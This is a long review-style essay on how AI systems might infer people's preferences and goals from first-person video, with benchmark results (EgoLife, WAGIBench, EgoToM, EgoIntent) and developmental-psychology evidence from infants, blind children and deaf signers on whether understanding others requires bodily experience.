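Fairly modest assumptions can reveal a lot about preferences. The paper describes research from 2015 in which Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred people's preferences and specific biases together. One of those biases is hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever is sooner. Suppose the chocolate brings 6 points of pleasure when she eats it and 10 points of discomfort the next day, and she divides each by one plus the number of days she has to wait for it. At four o'clock the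 pleasure counts for 6 and the discomfort for 5, so she eats it. A day earlier they would have counted for 3 and 3.3, and she would have planned to abstain.

An observer who assumes that people discount in this way can learn from her shopping. If she leaves chocolate off the list on Saturday but eats it whenever it is in the drawer, the pattern fits a wish to abstain, because she would probably put it on the list if she simply liked it. Long first-person recordings would help, since they would capture both what she buys and what she eats. But someone still has to decide that her choice on Saturday reflects her real preference better than her choice at four o'clock. Many people would accept that judgement about chocolate, but they might not accept it about a woman who plans every Saturday to work through the next weekend and then goes to the beach with her children.

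Another approach is to ask her. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, from stated preferences, which people report. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that choices are often a good enough guide, but point out that a person who fails at something achievable didn't necessarily want to fail. Statements can also mislead, because the order of the questions can change what people say about their values, and people are partly blind to their own biases. The woman might say that she is cutting down on chocolate only because her friend is on a diet.

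In the formal argument, a statement is one more piece of behaviour, so the assistant must still assume that she is usually sincere and knows herself fairly well. That assumption is much easier to accept than a theory about what glances at a drawer mean. If she says "I wish I didn't eat this every day", an assistant that trusts her can rule out most of the entries in the table at once. The microphones in her glasses would pick up such a remark, which may be more informative than hours of footage of her hands.

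### A week in the lives of six people

Preferences last over time, so a recording has to be long to show them. For *EgoLife*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) filmed six volunteers who shared a house for a week and organised an Earth Day party. The volunteers wore Aria glasses for about eight hours a day, while 15 fixed cameras recorded the common areas. After cleaning, the first-person footage came to 266 hours, or about 44 hours per person.

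The researchers used it to build a multiple-choice test with 500 questions about each volunteer, some of them about habits. The first results covered only one volunteer, Jake. On his habit questions, the models scored between 27.9% and 45.9%, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at the top. EgoGPT, which the team had fine-tuned on nine collections of egocentric video, scored lowest. The model it was built from scored 31.1%. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 61, so Jake's test seems to have 61 habit questions, and those two models differ by only two answers. That difference is too small to show whether the first-person training helped or hurt.

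Later systems improved by organising their memory. The best version of the system in *WorldMM* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) answered 75.4% of the habit questions correctly. It keeps a written record of events, a separate store of lasting facts about habits and relationships, and the images themselves, and GPT-5 selects which to search. The written record alone scored 70.5%, and the images alone 36.1%. The text therefore contained most of the information needed to answer questions about Jake's habits, although other models had to process the images and sound in the recordings to write it.

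For *EgoMemReason*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote harder questions about the same footage and discarded those that language models could answer without seeing the footage. The evidence for a typical question lies in about five clips spread over a day or more. The best of 17 systems scored 50% on what the benchmark calls spatial preference and 48% on patterns of activity, where guessing would give about 19%.

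None of these scores measures whether a model knows what someone likes or would rather have. In *EgoMemReason*, a "spatial preference" is the place where someone usually does something. Jake might always use his phone on the sofa because the charger is there. One habit question that Yeo and colleagues discuss depends on noticing that someone keeps using kitchen wet wipes. A model can answer it correctly without knowing whether the person likes them or would rather have a sponge. Annotators, helped by GPT-4o, wrote answers that describe what the volunteers did. A record of past behaviour can still help a model guess someone's current goal, which is why WAGIBench, a test of goal inference for wearable assistants, includes one.

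The way the team ran the week also limits what the footage can show. When a volunteer had been passive for a long time, for example lying down and watching TikTok, the staff gently encouraged them to do something more meaningful. That made the footage richer, but it cut short the kind of thing people often do but wish they didn't.

Developers have nonetheless begun to turn these habits into preferences, and they don't all make the same assumption. In *EgoSelf*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) group a wearer's actions, discard the infrequent ones, and have a language model summarise the rest as the wearer's preferences. They also train their model to predict what the wearer will do next. It scored 44.3% on the habit questions, but even perfect prediction would not show whether a habit reflects a preference. *Vinci2* (2026) gives an example of the opposite assumption. On the fifth day of the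 EgoLife footage, its assistant noticed a wearer checking a phone, found repeated phone use at social gatherings on earlier days, and suggested less screen time. The method in *EgoSelf* would presumably have recorded the same habit as something the wearer likes. Both assumptions are plausible, and the footage gives no reason to prefer either.

### Checking against what people report

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 check inferred preferences against what camera wearers say. For *AiGet* (2025), people wearing smart glasses rated how well the system's suggestions matched their interests and values, which tests the suggestions more than the system's picture of the person. *EgoVeil* (2026) comes closer, but only for privacy preferences. Ten people recorded about 6.1 hours of egocentric video and made repeated privacy decisions about selected frames, and the researchers tested their system against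 each person's decisions. The system can also ask the wearer when it most needs confirmation, but the study used earlier decisions in place of live answers.

The most direct test uses photo and video archives instead of glasses. For *To Memories and Beyond*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) recruited seven people, each with more than 350 photos and videos from several years. The participants explained what was happening in each, how they had felt, and what it suggested about their tastes. They also ranked options in new situations, such as which of two places they would enjoy more on a winter trip. The models had to reproduce those rankings from the archive.

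The score is the percentage of pairs that a model put in the right order, so random ordering would get 50. Given the whole history, three models scored between 57.9 and 59.2. The best variant in the paper, which gave GPT-5.4-mini a profile of each person's lasting tastes, reached 62.5. The same models did much better at recalling facts from the archives, scoring 72.5 to 82.6. Seven people are too few to support firm conclusions, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, knowing what someone did was not enough to predict what they would say they preferred.

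Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the owners' own words helped, by giving Gemini 3 Flash the images with and without the text containing those words. Without the text, its score for describing and explaining people's habits fell from 74.8 to 62.4, partly because the researchers had drawn those questions from the owners' explanations. Its score on the rankings, however, rose slightly, from 59.2 to 61.4. The researchers suspect that years of remarks contain too many contradictions for the model to weigh. One of their examples is a person who was vegan two years ago and went to a barbecue last week. Even with both facts, a model has to decide whether she changed her mind or gave in.

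## Whether understanding others requires experience of one's own

People often have to judge whether a friend has changed her mind or given in to temptation, and they can do so without a formal model of her preferences. One explanation is that they imagine themselves in her place, which philosophers and psychologists call simulation. Someone who has broken a diet at a barbecue, for example, can imagine being there again, notice what they would want and regret, and attribute the same feelings to their friend.

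The simulation hypothesis makes first-person training attractive. If people understand someone reaching for a jar because they have reached for jars themselves, a model trained only on text lacks that experience, and first-person footage of reaching might supply part of it.

The rival view is that people understand others by applying a theory of how minds work. They know, for example, that someone who wants coffee will look where she thinks it is, and that someone who didn't see it being moved will think it is still in the old place. An observer could be born with some of this knowledge, work it out by watching, or pick it up from conversation. Text contains a lot of this knowledge, so a language model could learn it without having had desires of its own.

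Inverse planning is compatible with both views. It needs a way to predict what a person with a given belief and goal would do, and the observer could use either their own planning or learned rules. Some AI agents work the first way and predict others by running their own policy. People may do both, simulating a grasp but relying on rules to understand a promise. The best evidence about which parts of understanding others depend on one's own experience comes from people who lack some of that experience: babies who can't yet grasp, people who have never seen, and people who grew up with little or no language.

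### Babies in sticky mittens

The direct matching hypothesis is the version of simulation that applies most directly to reaching. It holds that seeing an action activates the observer's own motor representation of that action (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016, *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*). Mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another individual do so, are the usual candidates for the mechanism.

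Babies seem to be best at predicting the actions they can perform. In one experiment that Robson and Kuhlmeier review, babies watched a hand reach for a large ball with a whole-hand grasp or a small ball with finger and thumb. Six-month-olds can usually manage the first grasp but not the second. They looked ahead to the target more readily when they saw a whole-hand grasp than when they saw a closed fist, but a finger-and-thumb grasp didn't help them. It did help babies of eight and ten months. But older babies have also watched more people pick up small things, so researchers needed to give some babies the experience of grasping and withhold it from others.

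In a 2005 study, Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham gave Velcro-covered mittens to three-month-olds, who can swat at a toy but can't yet pick it up. A teddy bear and a ball had matching Velcro, so a toy stuck to the mitten as soon as a baby touched it. The training lasted 200 seconds. Half the babies had it before the test and half afterwards.

The test closely resembled the toy-swapping experiment behind the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, except that the experimenter wore the same kind of mitten. Babies who had already trained looked longer when the experimenter switched to the other toy, as the older babies had in that experiment. The untrained babies showed no such difference.

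The training also showed babies a mitten moving toward a toy, so in 2014 Sarah Gerson and Woodward tested whether watching was enough. They paired each baby who trained with another who watched for the same amount of time. Only the babies who had trained treated the reach as directed at a goal.

### Pulling a cloth to get a toy

A reach for a toy has an obvious goal, but many actions have a more distant one. If a woman pulls a cloth towards her and then picks up the toy on it, she presumably wanted the toy. Twelve-month-olds understand this, but ten-month-olds don't respond consistently.

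Gerson, Mahajan and colleagues (2015), in *Shifting goals*, trained 48 eight-month-olds to pull a cloth to get a toy that was out of reach at its far end. Each baby had 13 attempts, and before each of the middle five, an experimenter showed the baby twice how to do it. The researchers counted an attempt as planned if the baby kept looking at the toy while pulling the cloth in one movement and then promptly touched the toy.

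Afterwards, the babies watched a woman pull one of two cloths and take the toy on it. Once the babies lost interest, the toys were swapped. The woman then grasped either the same cloth, now holding the other toy, or the other cloth, now holding the toy she had taken before.

Training worked for about half the babies. The 25 who planned at least three of their last four attempts looked 2.4 seconds longer when the woman went for the new toy than when she went for the new cloth. The other 23 looked 2.7 seconds longer when she went for the new cloth, as if they had thought the cloth was her goal. This may reflect their own experience, since beginners tend to concentrate on the tool they are struggling with.

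The researchers then tested 48 more babies. Half watched an experimenter solve the same problems, and half played with the cloths and toys separately. Neither group looked longer at one kind of reach than the other. The babies who watched saw an average of 24 well-planned pulls, while those who practised made only 6.4, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference. An earlier study, which taught ten-month-olds to fetch a toy with a cane, also found a benefit from practice and none from watching.

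The cloth study is weaker evidence than it first appears. The 48 babies who practised showed no overall effect, and one emerged only when the researchers split them by how well they had learned. Babies couldn't be randomly assigned to learn well, so although Gerson and colleagues found no difference between the two halves in age, attentiveness or initial skill, a baby who was about to work out what cloths are good for might have done well on both tasks anyway. The babies' skill before and after training together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in where they looked.

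These experiments also differ from egocentric video. A baby who practises sees her own hands from her own viewpoint and controls them, while a baby who watches sees someone else's hands from outside and doesn't control them. Egocentric video shows hands from the viewpoint of the person using them but gives the viewer no control, a combination neither group had. If the benefit of practice comes from the viewpoint, such video should provide it. If the benefit comes from trying to move something and seeing what happens, a robot might get it, but a model that only watches would not.

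### Doubts about the mittens

In *The sticky mittens paradigm* (2020), van den Berg and Gredebäck reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first use of the mittens in research on babies. They found the weakest evidence for the effect the theory most needs, an improvement in babies' own reaching. If babies understand others' reaches better because they have learned to reach, the training should produce this improvement. Only five studies had tested this with new data. Three found some benefit, though the benefit differed between studies, and two found none. In one of those two, babies who practised without sticky mittens later reached more than those who had worn them.

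The evidence that the mittens change how babies see other people's actions is more consistent. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies in favour. In one of them, the brains of four-month-olds who had trained with the mittens responded differently to a hand directed at an object than to one directed away from it. Babies don't usually show this difference until they are five or six months old, when they reach for things on their own.

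One of the six studies also counts against the theory. In 2019, Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Elizabeth Spelke found that babies who couldn't yet reach, and had no mitten training, already understood something about efficient reaching. The effect was larger in earlier experiments in which babies had trained, so the mittens may strengthen an understanding that is already there. Alternatively, a baby who has spent three minutes watching a toy stick to her hand may simply pay more attention to toys and hands in the test.

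Gerson and Woodward also found that trained babies no longer recognised the goal when the toys in the test differed from those in the training. A baby who had learned that people reach for things they want should have been able to apply this to any toy. But the training was extremely short, and more practice might produce a more general understanding.

Babies can also recognise goals they could not have pursued themselves. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe studies in which infants attribute goals to non-human agents and to a person shown making a physically impossible movement. Explaining goal recognition by mirror neurons raises similar problems. These neurons can respond to a robotic claw. They don't respond to a mimed grasp, although an observer who relied on them to identify the goal would need them to fire before she could tell that the grasp had none. In people with apraxia, a disorder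 of skilled movement, the ability to perform actions or the ability to recognise them can be impaired without the other.

One proposal, which reconciles much of this evidence, is that a baby first identifies a person's goal from other cues and then uses her own motor system to predict how the person will reach it. Experience of acting would then help mainly with predicting the movement, and the baby could understand goals without it.

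### People who have never seen

Someone blind from birth can't draw on her own experience of seeing to work out what another person has seen. If understanding others depended on that experience, she should have particular trouble judging, for example, whether a guest noticed the coffee jar on the shelf.

Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned the brains of adults who had been blind from birth while they reasoned about other people's mental states. The blind adults used the same network of brain regions as sighted people, including when they reasoned about beliefs that someone had formed by seeing. The researchers concluded that the network develops from innate factors and from abstract experience that isn't tied to one sense. MIT News reported that the researchers left open how much language contributes. Brain scans can show which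 regions people use to reason, but measuring how well they reason requires behavioural evidence.

Blind children seem to take longer to understand false beliefs. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested children aged seven to ten with spoken stories and a task using a thermos cup that turned out to contain sunflower seeds. The children answered first-order questions, about what someone wrongly believed, and second-order questions, about what one person thought another believed.

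| Children aged 7 to 10 | First-order score (out of 4) | Second-order score (out of 4) | Vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted (60) | 4.00 | 3.97 | 51.1 |
| Legally blind, with some sight (33) | 3.85 | 3.09 | 34.4 |
| Totally blind (23) | 3.17 | 2.30 | 33.9 |

The sighted children all got full marks from age eight, and the blind children from age 11. Among children with high verbal ability, the difference between blind and sighted children was no longer statistically significant. This suggests language can make up for missing sight, but the comparison is weak. The sighted children had much larger vocabularies, and nearly all got full marks, so the test couldn't measure how far ahead they might be.

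In a second test, which avoided this ceiling, 166 visually impaired people aged 7 to 19 tried to recognise social blunders in stories. Age and vocabulary predicted their scores, but degree of sight did not once the researchers had controlled for those two factors.

Other researchers have found no delay. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* describes evidence that delays mostly affect children whose blindness has a neurological cause, which could affect their reasoning directly. However, Yang and colleagues excluded children with brain injuries or premature births and still found a delay. They point out that one study that found no delay, *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*, included 21 children with low vision but only three who were totally blind.

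So sight probably helps children understand other minds sooner, but they can learn to do so without it. This counts against the idea that a model must see to understand what people see and believe. It doesn't refute simulation in general, because a blind child has a great deal of experience to draw on that a text-trained model lacks. She reaches for things, wants them, and sometimes finds that they aren't where she left them.

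### Sight without much language

Some deaf people have watched other people and acted among them all their lives, but with little access to language.

Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language after they came together in special schools. The first group grew up with a rudimentary form of it, and later groups made it richer. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) tested adults and adolescents who used the language and followed them for two years.

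The main test required little language. As Scientific American describes it, participants saw pictures of two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy left the room, and the other moved the toy. Participants then completed the story by choosing between a picture of the returning boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the toy's new location.

Adults who had learned an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language as children used few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false belief. Those whose language developed over the two years of the study also improved on the false-belief test. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language contributes something to this understanding that social experience alone doesn't.

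Deaf adults who have no shared sign language and rely on their own gestures, known as homesign, are a more extreme case. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience. The homesigners succeeded on tasks about what another person could see, but had limited understanding of false belief. Twenty-five years is roughly 146,000 waking hours, about 40 times the length of the footage in Ego4D, and these adults had been acting as well as watching.

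Language could help people understand others. Words such as "think" and "know" draw attention to mental states, which nobody can observe, and a sentence such as "she thinks the coffee is in the cupboard" lets a speaker describe a false belief without asserting it. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that understanding such sentences predicts how well language-delayed deaf children do on false-belief tests, even when the tests use as few words as possible.

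*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* also tested hearing Nicaraguans who spoke Spanish but had never been to school, and some of them failed. They had a full language, so schooling or familiarity with this kind of puzzle must matter too. That makes it harder to be sure why the homesigners failed.

Language may also help people answer questions about beliefs without making them quicker to notice beliefs for themselves. *False belief understanding in deaf children* (Meristo, Surian and Strid, 2024) compared hearing children aged four to eight with deaf children who had cochlear implants. The deaf children did better than chance when they heard the story in words, but not on two wordless versions. If a similar gap exists in AI models, a high score on written stories would be a poor measure of how well an assistant follows a person's beliefs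 as she moves around a kitchen.

None of these studies found that people without much language fail to recognise ordinary goals. A homesigner may well see that a woman is reaching for a jar to make coffee, but he seems to find it difficult to understand that she could be reaching into the wrong cupboard because she is mistaken about where the jar is.

### What language models miss about the body

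A text-trained language model is in nearly the opposite position to a homesigner. It has learned from more text than any person could read in a lifetime, but it has no body or senses.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some questions were about emotion, such as how exciting or calming the word "flower" is, or about how easy a thing is to imagine. Others asked how much a person experiences a flower by smell, or through movements of the torso. They then checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as people's ratings match one another.

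On the seven scales that weren't about a specific sense or movement, the models reached the human level in 16 of 28 comparisons. They reached it in four of 24 on the six sensory scales and in two of 20 on the five motor scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six sensory and motor successes.

In an earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, rated how visual words are. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. For leg and foot movements, the correlation rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. GPT-4 generally improved most on the scales most closely related to vision, as one would expect if the images had helped, but the two models differed in other ways that OpenAI didn't disclose. All four models are also old now.

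*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words, which are closer to intentions than flowers are. In one experiment, each model listed four associations for each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: perception and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and links to other words. For "art", an internal state might be awe.

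The models relied much more on word associations than people did, and they mentioned internal states much less. The best model's pattern of which words prompted which kinds of answer had a correlation of only about 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better, and taking images as input didn't close the gap. The original participants had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may have widened the gap. But a second experiment with different words and participants gave nearly the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92.

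The models did far better when the question named the property. When they were asked to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, thought, movement and 11 other properties, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.87. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't bring it up unprompted as people do. An assistant could have the same trouble. It may answer sensibly when asked whether a woman feels guilty about the chocolate, but not consider her guilt when it is in her kitchen and nobody asks.

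Fine-tuning can also narrow the sensory gap without giving a model any sensory experience. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how much they experience various things through each sense and body part. The correlation between the model's and people's arrangements of words by similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised it to 0.58 on English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's ratings of movement improved too.

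The model may have learned mainly how to fill in this kind of questionnaire. When Wu and colleagues trained it on a question-and-answer task instead, its ratings improved much less. Still, the improvement from fine-tuning makes it hard to treat poor ratings as proof that a model needs a body. Training on images evidently doesn't guarantee good ratings either, even for sight. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, but before the fine-tuning, its ratings of how visual words are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

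### Which side intentions fall on

None of these tests had models rate how closely a word relates to intention. The nearest scales in the experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues were thought, emotion, social life and a person's own movement. Rating words is also a different skill from working out what someone is doing. So the results don't show whether understanding intentions requires sensory experience, and it may be necessary for only some aspects of intention.

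When a woman reaches towards a shelf, the shape of her hand may show whether she is going for a large jar or a small spoon. Experience of acting is most likely to help with recognising this part of her intention, because babies seem to predict a grasp better once they can perform it. It is less likely to help explain why she wants the jar. She may have promised a guest coffee, or she may wrongly believe that the jar is full. People often talk and write about promises and mistakes, and the evidence from Nicaragua suggests that watching and acting are a poor substitute for that talk.

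If this division is right, first-person training should improve a model's guesses about the next few seconds more than its guesses about the guest or the empty jar. Video may not improve even the guesses about the next few seconds, since babies who only watched showed no measurable gain. But those babies watched for a few minutes. A model can watch for thousands of hours, and might learn from them what a baby learns by picking up a toy. Researchers have begun training models on video from head cameras worn by children.

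## How well models infer the goals of a camera wearer

Four tests from 2025 and 2026 use real first-person footage to measure how well models infer a camera wearer's goals. Their results differ widely, partly because they define goals differently. Models from 2024 did nearly as well as people at identifying a broad activity, such as gathering wheat, but the best model tested in 2026 was still well behind people at identifying the purpose of a movement lasting a few seconds.

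### Broad goals, beliefs and next actions

EgoToM has 351 questions about the camera wearer's goals, 334 about their beliefs and 354 about their next actions, all based on clips from Ego4D. Li and colleagues generated the questions with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2024. They gave it the narrations of a full five-minute clip, and it picked a moment when the wearer moved on to something new. It used what happened afterwards to generate the wearer's goal, the next three key actions, and a belief that would explain them. For the wrong answers, it used only the narrations up to that moment to generate other plausible goals, beliefs and actions.

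In one question, the wearer is working with wheat, and the test-taker must choose the goal from three options. The last frame fits more than one of them, but the earlier footage shows the wearer collecting and organising bundles. Some belief questions also depend on earlier footage. For instance, someone who has already checked a lawn mower's oil tank probably doesn't believe the oil is low.

Models can answer many questions like these with common sense alone, so Li and colleagues removed those that either of two language models consistently got right without footage or narration. They then checked the rest by hand.

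Most models got more than 80% of the goal questions right when they had enough context, compared with nearly 90% for people and 33% for guessing. On questions about beliefs and next actions, where guessing would give 25%, the best models got a little over 50%. People got 70% of the belief questions and 77% of the action questions right.

Goals were probably easier because of how GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers. A wrong goal could be a different activity, so a model could answer many goal questions by recognising what the wearer was doing. The wrong beliefs and actions all had to fit the true goal, and the belief questions required working out how far the wearer had got. GPT-5.4 may have done so poorly on MMToM-QA's goal questions because both options fit the same search of an apartment.

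The comparison with people is rough. Only four people took part, all from inside the company, and they answered 225 of the questions while watching at 1.5 times normal speed. With so few people, the small gap on goals could easily be wrong. The gaps on beliefs and actions are too large to dismiss, but the gap on actions may be partly due to the narrators' imprecise timestamps. The last frames sometimes show the next action beginning, and people may have been better than the models at noticing this.

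In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of wrong answers inside two open models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2.5-VL. They gave the models EgoToM's videos and questions without narrations, then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the classifiers worked best on the middle layers and less well on later ones, so some of the useful information seems to fade before the model answers. Adjusting the activity of selected parts of the models improved their answers substantially. However, Liu and colleagues calculated the adjustments from examples of right and wrong answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning what a right answer on this test tends to look like.

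### Goals an assistant could act on

Knowing that someone is doing laundry doesn't tell an assistant how to help. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench and defines a goal as something the wearer would want to do on a phone, such as setting a timer, adding bread to a shopping list or turning off a lamp. About two thirds of the goals are searches.

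The researchers wrote 165 short scripts and had 348 people act them out wearing Aria glasses. The 3,477 recordings average about 30 seconds each. In one script, the wearer puts something in a recycling bin and has a different kind of item ready to put in next. The wearer's goal is to find out whether that second item can be recycled.

The wrong options in the multiple-choice version came from other scripts. In one recording, someone looks at laundry and checks a coin purse. The options were to find a laundromat, learn how to clean a bagless vacuum cleaner, save the location of a car, or look up an urgent care clinic. Everyone who saw the question chose the laundromat, but the models averaged only 50% accuracy.

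Eleven people answered 584 questions about the clearest recordings. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people scored 93% and the best model 84%. When they didn't, people scored 97% and the best model 91%.

The models did much worse when they had to name the goal themselves. A separate language model scored each answer 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if it was borderline and 0 if it was irrelevant. Its rankings agreed with people's about as often as people's agreed with one another. GPT-4.1, from 2025, got 88% of the multiple-choice questions right but averaged 0.55 on this task, which was still the highest average of any model. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but the share of very relevant answers was probably lower because borderline ones earned half a point.

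A list of options rules out nearly everything a person might want, and an assistant in a kitchen, like MindZero's helper, doesn't get one.

Each recording also comes with a transcript of any speech, invented contents for seven phone apps, and descriptions of up to five earlier recordings by the same person. To find out what each source contributed, Veerabadran and colleagues picked out the recordings in which it was relevant, then compared models that had only the video with models that had the source as well. The extra information raised scores by up to 35% on multiple choice and 30% when models named the goal. These examples show how one model's guesses changed:

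| Information added to the video | Guess from the video alone | Guess with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Speech: the wearer isn't sure how to file taxes | Play relaxing music | Search for how to file taxes |
| Phone: cinema dates in the calendar and a trailer for *Inside Out 2* | Search for the cast of "Everything Movie" | Search for showings of *Inside Out 2* |
| Earlier recordings: the wearer played white noise at bedtime | Search for modern lamp designs | Start a relaxation exercise |

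Speech helped models infer goals more than phone data or earlier recordings did. But in the published examples where speech helped, the wearer nearly states the goal. One man, after hurting himself outdoors, says that he should look for a chiropractor online. A model that identifies his goal has understood what he said, which is useful in an assistant but isn't evidence that it can infer goals from behaviour.

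Phone data and earlier recordings helped less because most of what they contained was irrelevant. Keeping only the relevant phone entries raised scores by up to another 12%, while doing the same with the earlier recordings added at most 5.6%. Larger models were better at filtering out irrelevant information, though not always. One wearer's calendar contained a university application deadline, but the model responded to a Christmas tree in the room by suggesting a search for decorating ideas. It made the same suggestion after the researchers removed the irrelevant phone entries.

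Every recording in WAGIBench contains a goal that a phone can help with. A real assistant would also have to recognise when the wearer wants nothing from it, which would be much of the day. Veerabadran and colleagues say that testing this would require a new dataset.

### Steps cut off before the outcome

*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter-term goals. Annotators divided 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 steps of up to ten seconds and ended each clip just before the step's outcome became visible. A model has to describe in its own words what the wearer is trying to do, how the step serves the larger task, and what the wearer will do next.

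One kitchen clip ends as the wearer reaches for a packet of noodles. The expected answers are that the wearer is trying to grasp the packet, is making instant noodles, and will pick the packet up next. Annotators also listed other plausible next actions, in this case opening the packet and taking a bowl.

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the annotators' answer. Individual scores differed from human raters' by about ten points on average, but the errors mostly cancelled out, so a tested model's overall average is more reliable than its score on any one step. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo did best of the 15 models, averaging 55.1. It scored 58.0 for immediate goals, 63.6 for the purpose of the step and 43.8 for next actions.

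Three people answered the questions for a subset of 320 steps and averaged 70.7, while Doubao scored 53.8 on the same steps. The gap was 18.6 points on immediate goals, 16.9 on purposes and 15.3 on next actions.

People could say that a question was unanswerable, but Pan and colleagues scored that as zero, so the scores understate how well people did when they answered. People considered 92% of the questions about immediate goals answerable, but only 71% of those about next actions. Dividing each score by the percentage considered answerable gives about 86 for goals, next actions and purposes. People were therefore about as accurate on next actions as on goals when they answered, but they declined to answer questions about next actions more often.

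They had good reason to decline. For 29% of the steps, at least two of the three thought that nobody could reliably predict the next action, and for another 33% they saw several reasonable possibilities. If a model predicts that the wearer will take a bowl and she picks up the noodles, it loses marks even if the prediction was reasonable. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model with publicly available weights, scored only 30.4 for matching the next action. It scored 72.7 when a second language model judged whether its predicted actions were feasible. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but many of the "wrong" predictions were evidently sensible.

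### How much of the clip the models need

Pan and colleagues also varied the input to find out how the models reached their answers. They gave four models up to 16 frames from each of 640 steps, either in order or shuffled. In other versions, the models received only the first frame, only the last frame, or only the name of the scene, such as "kitchen".

| What the model received | Doubao | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3-VL-32B | Molmo2-8B |
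|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames in order | 48.4 | 45.0 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| The same frames, shuffled | 48.8 | 43.6 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Last frame only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| First frame only | 37.5 | 39.7 | 36.8 | 34.8 |
| Name of the scene only | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

Putting the frames in the right order reliably helped only Molmo2-8B, and by just 2.4 points. Three of the models did better with the last frame alone than with the whole clip, though for Doubao the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

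The last frame is useful because the annotators ended the clips just before the wearer achieved something, perhaps with their fingers almost on the noodle packet. A model that recognises the packet and has learned what people do with noodles can answer from this frame. Ending the clips half a second earlier lowered the four models' average score by 3.8 points. Extending them until the outcome was visible raised the score for immediate goals by 7.8 points.

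Inverse planning, by contrast, uses every action. A model that relies on a single picture could do well on EgoIntent and still get the cupboard example wrong, because a picture of the closed door wouldn't show that the woman had looked inside and taken nothing.

But perhaps few of these steps require the models to follow a sequence, so the experiment doesn't show that the models can't follow one. Pan and colleagues suggest building a harder set in which the final frame leaves the answer open.

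It is also uncertain whether one frame is better than the whole clip. In a separate experiment, the same four models saw the same steps with nearly the same frames, in order, and scored 3 to 8 points higher than in the top row of the table. All except Qwen3-VL-32B then beat their own last-frame scores. Slight differences in how the researchers prepared very short clips may explain the higher scores. It is safer to conclude that the last frame contains most of what these models use than that the other frames harm them.

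A separate experiment tested whether models do better with earlier context by adding the 15 seconds before a step. This lowered Doubao's score by 6.4 points, Qwen3.5-Plus's by 5.9 and Molmo2-8B's by 3.6. Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance.

However, the models always received 16 frames in total, so adding history left fewer frames for the step itself. With 15 seconds of history, a one-second step gets only about one frame, while a ten-second step gets about six. The losses averaged 10.5 points for steps shorter than a second and only 0.7 for steps of four to ten seconds, so they probably came mainly from having fewer frames of the step, and little from the history itself. A fairer test would keep all the frames of the step and add the history to them.

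EgoToM has the same limitation. Li and colleagues also spread a fixed number of frames over longer stretches of video, and the added footage helped the models little. Adding lines of narration, which didn't displace any other input, helped much more. People did no better with 30 seconds of video than with five, and sometimes abandoned a right answer after watching the longer clip. Li and colleagues suspect that the longer clip distracted people from the final moment, which the questions about beliefs and actions were about.

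EgoIntent has no belief questions, and even EgoToM's clips last only five minutes, so neither test can show what a model would gain from the longer record needed in the cupboard example.

### What gaze adds

*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eye-tracking data helps models understand intentions. Its benchmark, EgoGazeVQA, has 1,757 multiple-choice questions about 913 clips with recorded gaze. The model Qwen2.5-VL wrote the questions and answers from the frames, frame descriptions and gaze coordinates, and human reviewers removed the bad ones.

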